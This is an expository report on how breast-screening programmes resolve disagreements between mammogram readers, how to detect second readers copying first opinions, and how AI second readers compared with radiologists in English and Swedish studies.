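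The mammographer had flagged 337 of these women, of whom 40 had cancer (11.9%). She had passed the other 661, of whom 60 had cancer (9.1%). The difference could have been due to chance. Following her opinion would have avoided 601 false alarms but missed 60 cancers. Dismissing 661 of the women at random would have missed about 66, so her opinion was barely better than random selection.

One possible reason is that the radiologists could see her note before they disagreed, so it gave them little new information. Cancer was also more common among women in whom she had flagged microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), at 17 of 56, than among those in whom she had flagged a mass, at 16 of 212. Coolen and colleagues conclude that her opinion is not a suitable way to settle disagreements.

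Arbitration looks much safer in an Italian study by Caumo and colleagues (2011), which Hackney and colleagues also summarise. The readers disagreed about 298 women, six of whom had cancer. A single arbitrator with more than 30 years' experience cleared 216 of the women and missed one of the cancers. The arbitrator may have been unusually good, but the cases were also different. The Italian readers flagged 6.8% of all women, twice the Dutch rate, and only 2% of the women they disagreed about had cancer, compared with 10% in Coolen's series. When readers flag women readily, an arbitrator can dismiss most disagreements with little risk of missing a cancer.

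### Disagreements that never reach arbitration

Arbitration can resolve only the disagreements that readers record. At the disagreement rates that Cooper and colleagues found in England, about 1,930 of every 5,000 first-reader recalls would go to arbitration if the second reader were blinded, and 1,650 if not. With unblinded reading, the other 280 women would be recalled without arbitration because the second reader had agreed with the first.

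Arbitrators would probably have cleared most of these 280 women. Cooper's totals imply that arbitrators recalled about 23% of disputed cases in the blinded group and 17% in the unblinded group, assuming that every recall both readers agreed on stood. At those rates, they would have cleared between 215 and 230 of the 280. The real number cleared may be lower, since second readers are probably more willing to agree to a recall if the finding looks suspicious. Differences between centres may also explain part of the 280.

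Some English centres also arbitrate recalls on which both readers agree, and Norway does this as standard. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes the Norwegian process. Two radiologists scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gave a 2 or higher, they discussed the case and called in a third radiologist if they couldn't agree. A recall that one reader copied from the other would therefore still be reviewed. Both radiologists flagged 14,204 of the 487,118 women and dismissed 3,234 of these after discussion.

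Dismissing a recall is riskier when both readers wanted it than when only one did. Among women who were flagged and then dismissed, the Norwegian figures work out at 6.2 interval cancers per 1,000 when both radiologists had flagged them and 3.6 per 1,000 when only one had. In English services, reviewing agreed recalls would also roughly double the work of arbitration, because they are about as common as disagreements. Blinding adds only about two arbitration cases per 1,000 women and, unlike a review of agreed recalls, prevents the second reader from copying a decision not to recall.

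### A third reader or a group?

Hackney and colleagues found no study that directly compared how accurately a single third reader and a group judge discordant mammograms. Some services prefer groups because they expect groups to miss fewer cancers or because staff can learn from the discussion, but the review found no evidence that groups miss fewer. Both methods are common in England, where 13 centres in the CO-OPS trial used a third reader and 33 used a group. European guidance doesn't help services choose between the two, because the evidence table from ECIBC, the European Commission's breast cancer initiative, combines consensus and arbitration in one category.

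The closest evidence comes from comparisons between English screening units. Blanks and colleagues (1998), a study included in Hackney's review, found that units with arbitration recalled more women at repeat screens than units with consensus (4.0% compared with 3.1%) and found about 12% more invasive cancers after adjustment for age. But "consensus" in that study meant recalling only women whom both readers had flagged, so it can't show whether discussion works.

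Hackney's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units*, examined all 80 English units. Neither the recall rate nor the detection of small cancers differed significantly between units with different arbitration strategies. Units also differ in their staff and in the women they screen, so a modest advantage for one strategy could have gone unnoticed.

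Healy and colleagues studied group consensus at a screening centre in Dublin, reviewing 187,333 screens from 2010 to 2014. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*, readers disagreed about 1.3% of the screens. Three to five radiologists, sometimes including the original readers, discussed these cases at regular meetings and recalled 40% of the women.

Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* reports that 2,565 women were discussed and 108 cancers were found among those recalled. Of the 1,285 women who returned for a later screen, 12 had cancer at the site that had originally caused concern. Consensus therefore probably delayed a few diagnoses, although AuntMinnieEurope reports that it reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. The true number may be higher than 12, because the centre's records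 of interval cancers were poor.

The Dublin meetings spared about 1,500 women a hospital visit, well over 100 for each of the 12 known misses. The Dutch ratio was only 17 to one, but the difference doesn't show that a group is better than a third reader. Every woman in the Dutch study had hospital tests, so the researchers knew about all the cancers those tests found. In Dublin, a dismissed cancer counted only if it came to light later and someone recorded it.

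In the Norwegian data, interval cancers occurred in 3.9 per 1,000 women dismissed at consensus, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 women whom both radiologists had passed. But the rate was also 3.5 per 1,000 among women who had been recalled and cleared by hospital tests. Some women may have a higher risk of cancer, or breasts that are harder to read, so recalling everyone dismissed at consensus would not necessarily have prevented most of the interval cancers in that group. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more personalised follow-up for such women.

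Larger groups can be more accurate than a single reader without meeting. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, simulated votes by groups drawn from 101 American radiologists who had separately read 182 test mammograms. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. With a suitable threshold for recall, a group of five could recall 86.1% of the women with cancer at a similar false positive rate. With a stricter threshold, it could lower the false positive rate to 22.6% while finding about as many cancers as one radiologist. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

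Wolf and colleagues propose using such votes only when the first two readers disagree, but they tested them on all the mammograms. The gains could be smaller when readers disagree, because those cases are harder and the voters are more likely to make the same mistakes. Small groups may also be better at avoiding false alarms than at finding disease. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine X-rays, majority votes by groups of three or five improved specificity, but the gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant until groups reached seven.

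### What an arbitrator should see

Arbitrators often know what the original readers decided. In three of the British studies that Hackney and colleagues summarise, the third reader could see both earlier opinions. In a 2004 Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, three panel members knew that the readers had disagreed but didn't see one another's decisions. None of these studies compared arbitrators who could see the earlier opinions with those who couldn't. Hackney concluded from a national survey that seeing the earlier opinions may bias arbitration.

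An arbitrator can't be completely blind, because a case only goes to arbitration when two readers disagree. It also helps the arbitrator to know where the disputed finding is, since they might otherwise look at the wrong part of the breast and clear the woman. But the arbitrator doesn't need to know which reader wanted the recall.

Showing an arbitrator the readers' names could easily affect the decision. In the Scottish study *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, second readers tended to agree with more experienced first readers. An arbitrator who sees that a junior reader recalled a woman and a senior reader did not may likewise side with the senior reader.

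The software could show the arbitrator the images and the location of the finding, but hide the readers' names and the order in which they read. As in a staged pathology review, the arbitrator would record a decision before seeing the readers' reasons. If a group arbitrates, each member could record a decision before the discussion. None of the studies tested this arrangement, but it would add little work.

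### Seniority and group pressure

Discussion is only useful if a reader with a good argument can change a colleague's mind. According to Hackney and colleagues, this can fail when one dominant reader decides the outcome or when readers say what they think the others want to hear. In a Finnish study of 200 test cases, Hukkinen and colleagues (2006) combined the readers' separate decisions without discussion so that no reader could overrule another.

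The evidence doesn't show how often seniority or group pressure decides a real case. Hackney and colleagues call for research on how groups reach their decisions. In a Spanish programme, two radiologists settled 98.1% of their 2,556 disagreements by discussion and sent only 48 to a senior colleague. In the 2004 Dutch study, discussion settled only 45% of 332. The Spanish radiologists may have been better at resolving difficult cases or quicker to give in, but the figures don't show which.

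Some programmes limit a group's power to overrule a worried reader. In Norway, according to the review, a group couldn't dismiss a finding that a reader had scored 3 or higher unless that reader agreed. At an earlier stage of the Irish programme, any panel member could insist on a recall after the discussion. Such rules stop a group from overruling a junior reader who has spotted a cancer, but they also let one overcautious member cause many false alarms. In the invented example, letting any member recall a woman led to 137 false alarms, compared with 29 under a majority vote.

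### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed cancer. Call this number R. Compared with recalling every disagreement, arbitration avoids F false alarms and misses M cancers. It does less harm overall if:

R < F ÷ M

In the invented example, a third reader avoids 224 false alarms but misses six cancers, so arbitration is better if R is below about 37. Dismissing all 300 women would avoid another 56 false alarms but miss another 14 cancers. That would be better only if a missed cancer were no worse than four false alarms, which few people would accept.

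The Dutch results with blinding suggest three ranges:

| One missed cancer is as bad as | Rule that does least harm |
|---|---|
| More than about 30 false alarms | Recall every disagreement |
| About 12 to 30 false alarms | Arbitrate low-suspicion findings and recall the rest |
| Fewer than about 12 false alarms | Arbitrate every disagreement |

These limits are rough because they rest on only 28 missed cancers, and they wouldn't suit a programme whose readers flag far more women. The Italian arbitrator's ratio of 215 to one would favour arbitration at almost any plausible value of R, but it rests on a single missed cancer.

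A panel can use the same reasoning to decide how many votes a recall needs. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that a majority vote is often not the best rule when a group can make two kinds of error. In the invented example, letting any one panel member recall a woman is better than a majority vote if R is above about 28.

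It would be a mistake to assume that disputed cancers are harmless and set R low. In Norway, cancers that only one radiologist had flagged were smaller than those both had flagged (a median of 11 mm versus 14 mm), and more of them were DCIS. But the interval cancers in women dismissed at consensus had a median size of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes. They were about as advanced as the interval cancers in women whom both radiologists had passed.

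The cost of a third reading is unlikely to change the choice of method. In one of the British studies in Hackney's review, Mucci and colleagues (1999) put it at about £1, compared with £101 for a hospital assessment. A meeting of several radiologists costs more than a third reading.

A programme can measure its own F and M by repeating the Dutch experiment. For a trial period, it would recall every woman the readers disagree about, while a third reader records a decision that doesn't affect her care. Hospital tests would then show how many false alarms the third reader would have avoided and how many cancers that reader would have missed. A small programme might need several years of cases, since even the Dutch researchers counted only a few dozen missed cancers in two years of screening.

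## How to check whether second readers catch errors or copy the first report

When second readers almost always agree with the first, a service can't tell from that agreement alone whether its double reading works. Agreement would be high if both readers were accurate, but also if the second reader copied the first report.

### Two services with the same agreement

Suppose two services each screen 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. In both, the first reader recalls 500 women, including 60 of the 80 with cancer. In service A, a blinded second reader examines every mammogram. In service B, the second reader never looks at the images, but copies the first decision for eight women in ten and recalls one in 20 of the others at random.

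| Service A: second reader examines the images | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not recall |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 405 women, 50 with cancer | 95 women, 10 with cancer |
| First reader does not recall | 95 women, 10 with cancer | 9,405 women, 10 with cancer |

| Service B: second reader copies or guesses | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not recall |
|---|---|---|
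| First reader recalls | 405 women, 49 with cancer | 95 women, 11 with cancer |
| First reader does not recall | 95 women, none with cancer | 9,405 women, 20 with cancer |

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In both services the readers agree about 9,810 women, or 98.1%. Each reader recalls 5% of women, so by chance they would agree about 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.981 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.80 in both services, even though the second reader in service A finds ten of the 20 cancers that the first reader missed and the second reader in service B finds none.

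Kappa also depends on how common recalls are, which makes it hard to compare between groups. In the English records of blinded readings analysed by Quinn and colleagues, readers agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screen and 97.2% at later ones, when they had earlier mammograms for comparison, but kappa was 0.62 in both cases. At later screens, kappa was higher for women with cancer (0.80) than for those without (0.51), although readers agreed less often on the women with cancer.

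Quinn and colleagues recommend other measures for screening, including PABAK, which for a yes-or-no decision is twice the percentage agreement minus one. PABAK makes groups easier to compare, but it's even worse than kappa at exposing an idle reader. At later screens, a second reader who recalled nobody would have agreed with the first on 96.1% of women and scored a PABAK of 0.92, close to the real readers' 0.94, while the idle reader's kappa would have been zero.

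Agreement is more informative when split by the first reader's decision. Quinn's blinded second readers agreed with 63% of first-reader recalls at first screens and 61% at later ones, and with 97% and 99% of decisions not to recall. Because first readers decide not to recall about 95% of women, agreement on those decisions dominates any overall measure. In the totals published by Cooper and colleagues, second readers agreed with 61% of recalls when blinded and 67% when not, but kappa calculated from those totals rises only from 0.62 to 0.66, a change few managers would notice.

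### Swapping the readers in Scotland

When the same two people sometimes swap reading order, comparing kappa between the two orders can reveal the first reader's influence on the second. Independent readers should agree about equally often whoever goes first, but the rate of agreement may depend on the order when the second reader can see the first's decision.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* used this idea on 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, read between 2015 and 2020. Second readers started blinded but could look at the first reader's opinion and name. The 11 readers had 1 to 20 years' experience. They formed 81 pairs, where two people counted as two pairs if each sometimes read first.

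Average kappa was 0.58, and agreement was higher when the first reader was more experienced than the second. The correlation between kappa and the second reader's extra years of experience was −0.395 (p < 0.001), so the experience gap accounted for about 16% of the variation in kappa between pairs. For four of the ten readers who could be tested in both positions, agreement differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second.

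The most natural explanation is that junior readers looked at their senior colleagues' decisions and went along with them, but the service's records didn't show who had looked. Readers may also behave differently when reading first than when reading second, even if they don't see the other reader's decision. For example, a new reader might recall more of the doubtful cases when reading first, knowing that a senior colleague will check them.

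Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across reader pairs, but the extreme values are hard to interpret. One pair read only 118 cases, which would include about five recalls at the service's recall rate of 4.4%.

The researchers found no link between a pair's agreement and its cancer detection rate, and concluded that they saw no adverse effect on outcomes. This is weak reassurance because the 712 cancers average about nine per pair, and the analysis didn't include interval cancers, where copied misses would be most likely to appear.

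Higher agreement did reduce the arbiters' workload. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than one with a kappa of 0.4. A service that judged readers by how few cases they sent to arbitration would therefore reward copying.

### Why pathology's error rates can't be ranked by blinding

For decades, pathology departments have published the results of both blinded and unblinded second reviews. If blinding prevents copying, we might expect the blinded reviews to find more errors.

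In *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995), Lind and colleagues describe a department where, for six months, a second pathologist checked every diagnostic biopsy before the report went out. They also rechecked a sample of the department's earlier cases. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) covers patients whom other hospitals sent to Johns Hopkins for treatment. In *Pathologist Review* (2006), Dahl lists studies by Whitehead and by Renshaw, and *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* cites others by Weydert and by Abt. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* counts the discrepancies recorded over two years in Wigan and Salford, England.

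| Study | Kind of review | Cases | Serious discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehead, 1984 | Surgical cases, before the final report | 3,000 | 0.96% |
| Lind, 1995 | All diagnostic biopsies, before the final report | 2,694 | 1.2% |
| Lind, 1995 | Sample of earlier cases | 480 | 1.7% |
| Renshaw, 2003 | Biopsies, blinded | 5,000 | 0.08% |
| Weydert | General surgical pathology, blinded | – | 0.29% |
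| Johns Hopkins, 1999 | Patients referred for treatment | 6,171 | 1.4% |
| Abt | Patients referred for treatment | – | 5.5% |
| Wigan and Salford, 2022–23 | Recorded discrepancies of all kinds | 38,824 | 0.07% |

Blinding is very unlikely to be why blinded reviewers found serious errors at lower rates, because the blinded and unblinded studies also differ in almost everything else.

Studies of second readings define a serious error differently. A College of American Pathologists review of 116 studies found 81 different definitions of a major discrepancy, according to *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*. Lind counted any diagnostic error that could directly affect the patient's care. Johns Hopkins counted only changes with a major effect on treatment or prognosis, and left out changes of tumour grade or stage. Renshaw's blinded reviewers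 found minor discrepancies in 8.88% of biopsies, over a hundred times as many as major ones. If another department had classed one in ten of those minor discrepancies as major, the major discrepancy rate would have been 0.97%, about the same as Whitehead's.

The rate of changed diagnoses also depends heavily on the type of tissue. At Johns Hopkins, second opinions changed 9.5% of diagnoses from serosal surfaces (the linings of the chest and abdomen), 5.1% from the female reproductive tract and 0.6% from the lung. Two equally careful hospitals could therefore report rates that differ eightfold if one mostly reviewed gynaecological cases and the other mostly reviewed lung cases.

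Departments also select cases and count errors in different ways. Nobody in Wigan and Salford reread all 38,824 specimens for the audit, so its rate covers only discrepancies that someone noticed and recorded. The departments recorded nearly four times as many discrepancies in 2023 as in 2022, more likely because recording improved than because diagnosis suddenly got worse.

Trotter and Bruecks (2003), in *Interpretation of skin biopsies by general pathologists*, call blinded review an unbiased method of finding errors. Blinding removes the bias of seeing the first diagnosis, but the measured error rate still depends on which cases a department reviews and which errors it counts.

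Reviews of referred patients also undercount missed cancers. People usually travel to a cancer hospital because a pathologist has found cancer, so the reviewer seldom sees slides from patients whose cancer the first pathologist missed. California Healthline's *SECOND OPINIONS* notes that the Johns Hopkins study didn't track patients wrongly told that they were free of cancer. The study's lead researcher, Epstein, thought the true error rate was nearer 2% than 1.4%.

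Nakhleh, who co-chaired the College's 2015 guideline on reducing diagnostic errors, told Paxton (2015) that missed lesions make up as much as 70% of interpretive errors. If a hospital makes ten interpretive errors and seven are missed lesions, a review limited to its cancer diagnoses can find at most three. This is another reason to include some biopsies with a benign first diagnosis.

None of the key questions in the College of American Pathologists' 2026 guideline covers whether the reviewer should see the first diagnosis. They compare targeted review with random review, usual review or no review. The College bases its recommendation to review cases on 52 studies, 40 of them retrospective and none listed as a randomised trial.

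### Scoring a colleague's report

Many American radiologists check one another's work through RADPEER, a scoring system run by the American College of Radiology. A radiologist who compares a new scan with an older one also scores the colleague's report on the older scan. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes the current scale, on which 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a miss that the first reader should have avoided. A letter after the number shows whether the discrepancy matters clinically.

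This second reading is unblinded and done after the fact, and a score of 1, meaning agreement, takes the least effort. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports discrepancies of any kind in 2.9% to 4.4% of reviews in earlier studies and 0.7% in its own pilot. Someone who gave every report a 1 without opening the older images would therefore agree with a conscientious reviewer more than 95% of the time.

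In one institution, individual radiologists gave a score of 2 to between 0% and 7.3% of the reports they reviewed. A reviewer at the bottom of that range might have colleagues who make few errors, or might not be checking their reports. Reviewers' scores are also inconsistent. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* reports a kappa of only 0.11 among 21 specialists who scored the same set of discrepancies, and 0.20 with the scale reduced to two levels.

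The setting affects the disagreement rate as much in radiology as in pathology. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants who finalised trainees' reports disagreed with them on 14% of 1,250 CT scans. The consultants could see the trainees' reports, but they had to sign the final versions themselves, and trainees probably make more mistakes than qualified colleagues.

*Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* comes closest to a direct comparison with blinded scoring. PACS is the software in which radiologists view images. Twenty-four radiologists had been entering their reviews on the RADPEER website until a new tool began prompting them to review randomly chosen earlier examinations and hid the name of the colleague who had written the report. Their average rate of significant discrepancies rose from 0.19% in the four months before the change to 0.93%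 in the four months after, according to Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies*. Another 14 radiologists kept the old method and reported no significant discrepancies.

A fivefold rise suggests that the old method missed or concealed many disagreements. The reviewers could still read the report, so the rise doesn't show what blinding would do. The tool also took fewer clicks and stopped people from choosing easy cases, and either change could explain the increase. The radiologists also weren't randomly assigned to use it.

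Blinded scoring is practical. In the pancreatic cancer study, reviewers first reassessed the scans without the original report, and one of them then read the report and scored it. A department could use the same order for routine peer review. In the study, however, the reviewer also learned where the tumour eventually appeared before scoring the report. A department should withhold that information until the report is scored, because most misses look less understandable to someone who already knows where to look.

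### An audit that can detect copying

The audit starts with a log like the one a staged review produces, which records the second reader's initial decision and any later change separately. The software should also record the time of each entry and whether the reader opened the first opinion early, which the Scottish service's data couldn't show. The changes are worth counting by outcome. If a second reader withdraws 40 recalls after seeing that the first reader did not recall the women, the service could send all 40 to arbitration to find out how many withdrawals were mistakes.

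The software has to randomise disclosure, as the dermatopathology trial did, because a log can't show how the reader would have decided under the other arrangement. For each case, it either shows the first decision from the start or hides it until the second reader has recorded their own. The first reader must not know which will happen, since first readers in England recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The analysis should keep each case in the group the software assigned, even if some readers ignored the first decision when they could see it, because regrouping the cases would compare readers who like to look with readers who don't.

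The auditors then compare the groups separately for cases the first reader recalled and cases the first reader passed. This comparison measures how much the first report influenced second readers, but not whether the influence was harmful. A second reader who agrees with more recalls may be copying mistakes or noticing real cancers that the first reader pointed out.

Cases with a known error can help show whether second readers catch errors or copy the first report. A screening service takes mammograms showing cancers that the first reader missed, removes anything that identifies the women, and adds the mammograms to ordinary batches with the original "no recall" decision. Nobody's care depends on the second reading, because doctors have already diagnosed these women. The best cases are cancers that blinded readers catch about half the time, because a cancer that everyone or no one catches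 can't reveal copying.

The inserted cases should be rare, and the first decision should be right in many of them. Readers who often see wrong first decisions will learn to distrust them, and the audit will then underestimate how much readers copy in ordinary work. The service should tell readers about the audit, but not which cases are in it. Pathology departments can do the same with relabelled slides, including some early cancers that the first pathologist called benign.

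The results of such an audit might look like this:

| Second reader's decision | First decision hidden | First decision shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first reader's recall | 62% | 70% |
| Recalls a woman whom the first reader passed | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Catches an inserted cancer that the first reader missed | 50 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

These invented readers copy in both directions. The last two rows are more serious than the first, because they mean that second readers who see the first decision miss cancers they would otherwise have found. If only the first row differed, as in the English data, the service's main problem would be unnecessary recalls.

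### How many cases the audit needs

The number of cases needed in each group depends on the two proportions the auditors want to tell apart, p₁ and p₂:

cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% power, so the audit would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Cooper and colleagues estimated that an English second reader had a 69.8% chance of agreeing with a recall at a woman's first screen with blinding, and a 74.7% chance without. Detecting that difference would require 7.85 × (0.211 + 0.189) ÷ 0.049², or about 1,300 first-reader recalls per group.

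If first readers recall 5% of women, that takes about 26,000 screens per group, or 52,000 in all. The Scottish service had 98,829 screening appointments in just over four and a half years, so it would need nearly two and a half years to reach that total. Several centres could pool their results and finish sooner.

The same 26,000 screens would also help show whether second readers copy decisions not to recall. Blinded English second readers recalled 2.33% of the women whom the first reader had not recalled after a first screen. An audit of this size could detect a fall of roughly a sixth, to about 1.97%. It would very likely detect an effect as large as the one in the Dutch programme.

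These figures treat every reading as independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If the software randomises case by case, each reader contributes to both groups, and differences between readers largely cancel out. If the service instead assigns whole readers to one group or the other, it has to multiply the number of cases by:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of first-reader recalls each second reader judges, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one reader's decisions are. With 65 recalls per reader and an assumed ICC of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.28. Each group in the audit would then need about 3,000 recalls, 60,000 screens and 46 readers.

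The main reason to insert known cases is that missed cancers are much rarer than recalls. An audit needs about 90 readings of missed cancers per group to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 30% one. In Quinn's data, first readers missed roughly two cancers per 1,000 women at later screens, counting cancers that the second reader flagged or that appeared before the next screen. Without inserted cases, an audit would have to screen about 41,500 women per group to get 90 missed cancers, then spend three years collecting interval cancers. With inserted cases, ten readers could each read about nine per group within a few months.

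A pathology department would also need a large sample to compare hidden and shown first diagnoses. Suppose Lind's reviewers would find serious errors in 1.2% of biopsies with the first diagnosis hidden and 0.6% with it shown. The department would need about 3,900 biopsies per group, or some 17 months of work, to detect even that large a difference. Its reviews already took four hours of pathologists' time a day, so including a few dozen old slides to test whether the reviewers were really checking would add comparatively little work.

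## How to use AI alongside human readers in breast screening

A screening programme can use AI in two ways. The software can read each mammogram independently, and the programme then compares its decision with a radiologist's. Alternatively, the radiologist can see the software's score, or the areas it has marked, while reading. If the software receives only the images, a radiologist's opinion can't influence its output, so only the human readers can be anchored by another reading.

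### AI in place of the second reader

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on past screens of 115,973 women from five NHS services. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the screen, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen three years later. By this demanding standard, the first human reader found 43.7% of the cancers and the AI flagged 54.1%.

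The AI also recalled more women than the first reader (6.5% compared with 5.5%). A news article by O'Hare for Imperial College London reports that the AI had fewer false positives than human readers. That is consistent with the results for women at their first screen, of whom the AI recalled 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%. But across all women, the AI's specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's (94.3% compared with 95.2%).

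The first readers missed about 1,127 of the 2,001 cancers. Kelly's published rates imply that the human second readers flagged about 120 of the missed cancers, and that the AI would have flagged about 310. The AI therefore seems less likely than a human second reader to repeat the first reader's mistakes, and blinding two similar radiologists can't achieve that. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it recalled more women and because the human second readers could see the first decision at four of the five services. The AI also marked the exact site in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged.

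These figures describe readings before arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when people settle disagreements between a radiologist and the software. They started with 50,000 women from two of the same services, both in London, and could include 45,602 of them. In one arm they kept the two original human decisions, and in the other they replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's.

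Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, decided afresh the 8,732 cases sent to arbitration from the two arms. Each pair looked at the current mammograms and any earlier ones, then saw the first two readers' decisions or, in the AI arm, the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every recall.

| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
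|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, over 39 months | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Initial readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations, centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 (3.9%) | 2,158 (9.4%) |
| Arbitrations, centre 2 (all recalls) | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |

The study tested whether the AI arm was non-inferior, meaning no more than five percentage points worse in sensitivity or specificity. The AI arm met this standard easily, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. The small differences in recall and cancer detection could be due to chance.

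Halving the initial readings saves less than half the work, because the AI could not process 8.7% of women, such as those with implants, who would still need two human readers. Arbitration also more than doubled at centre 1. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, and estimate that the time saved is 36% and 44% at the two centres. Their baseline seems to exclude the time already spent on arbitration. Including it reduces the saving to about 33% at centre 1 and 34% at centre 2, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues estimated by simulation.

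Some of the extra arbitration may have come from blinding rather than from AI, since the original second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision and the software could not. But in Cooper's English data, blinding a human second reader added only about two arbitrations per 1,000 women, compared with the 55 per 1,000 that the AI added at centre 1.

### The 93 correct recalls that arbitrators overruled

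Arbitration removed most of the AI arm's apparent advantage in finding cancers early. The study included 371 interval and next-round cancers, all of which screening had missed at the time. Warren's percentages imply that, before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 124 of these, while either of two human readers flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 remained flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm.

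Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly recalled. According to the paper, 13 had cancers found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the work, also gives the total as 93. Arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls (74%).

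Based on the share of women in whom it marked something, the AI flagged roughly 332 of the cancers found at the original screen and 105 of those found later. Arbitrators dismissed 93 of these correct recalls, about 4% of the first group and 76% of the second. They dismissed almost the same share of false recalls as of the second group, so they apparently couldn't tell a cancer that nobody had yet found from a false alarm when the AI flagged it.

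It isn't obvious that the arbitrators should have recalled these women. Expert radiologists had marked the true site of the cancer for 84 of the 93, and in 36 of these the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. A recall might still have found the cancer, but the arbitrators had no good reason to order one. In another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these dismissals are the hardest to defend. The remaining 24 cases were mixed, and most had a correct box among incorrect ones.

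Earlier mammograms probably explain some of the dismissals. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. Google's software doesn't look at earlier images, but radiologists generally worry less about a finding that hasn't changed (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, doctoral thesis, Radboud University). The readers said that earlier images had affected their decision in about two thirds of these cases (65.7% in the paper's results, but 71% in its discussion).

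Readers' trust in the AI also mattered. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications. The software showed them a box without a reason or a level of confidence, so they couldn't tell a high-confidence flag from a low-confidence one.

In London, overruling the AI avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer dismissed, or 48 counting only the cancers the AI had at least partly located. In the Dutch study, third radiologists arbitrating between two blinded colleagues avoided 17 per cancer dismissed. On these figures, sending the AI's recalls to arbitration was better than accepting them all, unless one missed cancer is worse than a few dozen false alarms. Dismissing cancers did less harm in London than in the Dutch study, however, because most of those cancers had also not been recalled after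 two humans read the scans.

No woman's care depended on the arbitrators' decisions, and only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before. Both facts could have affected how readily they dismissed the AI.

### Three blinded readers in Stockholm

An earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as a blinded reader in live screening (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' decisions. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and could see the AI's score and marks.

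Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

One radiologist and AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. As in London, the AI pair sent more women to discussion, in this trial 21% more, and people then cleared enough of them to remove the excess. The trial counted only cancers found at screening, so it can't show whether fewer women went on to have interval cancers.

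The difference between the last column and the first shows that the radiologists seldom recalled a woman whom only the AI had flagged. They recalled 87 of these 1,898 women (about 5%), and 19 of the 87 had cancer. They recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged.

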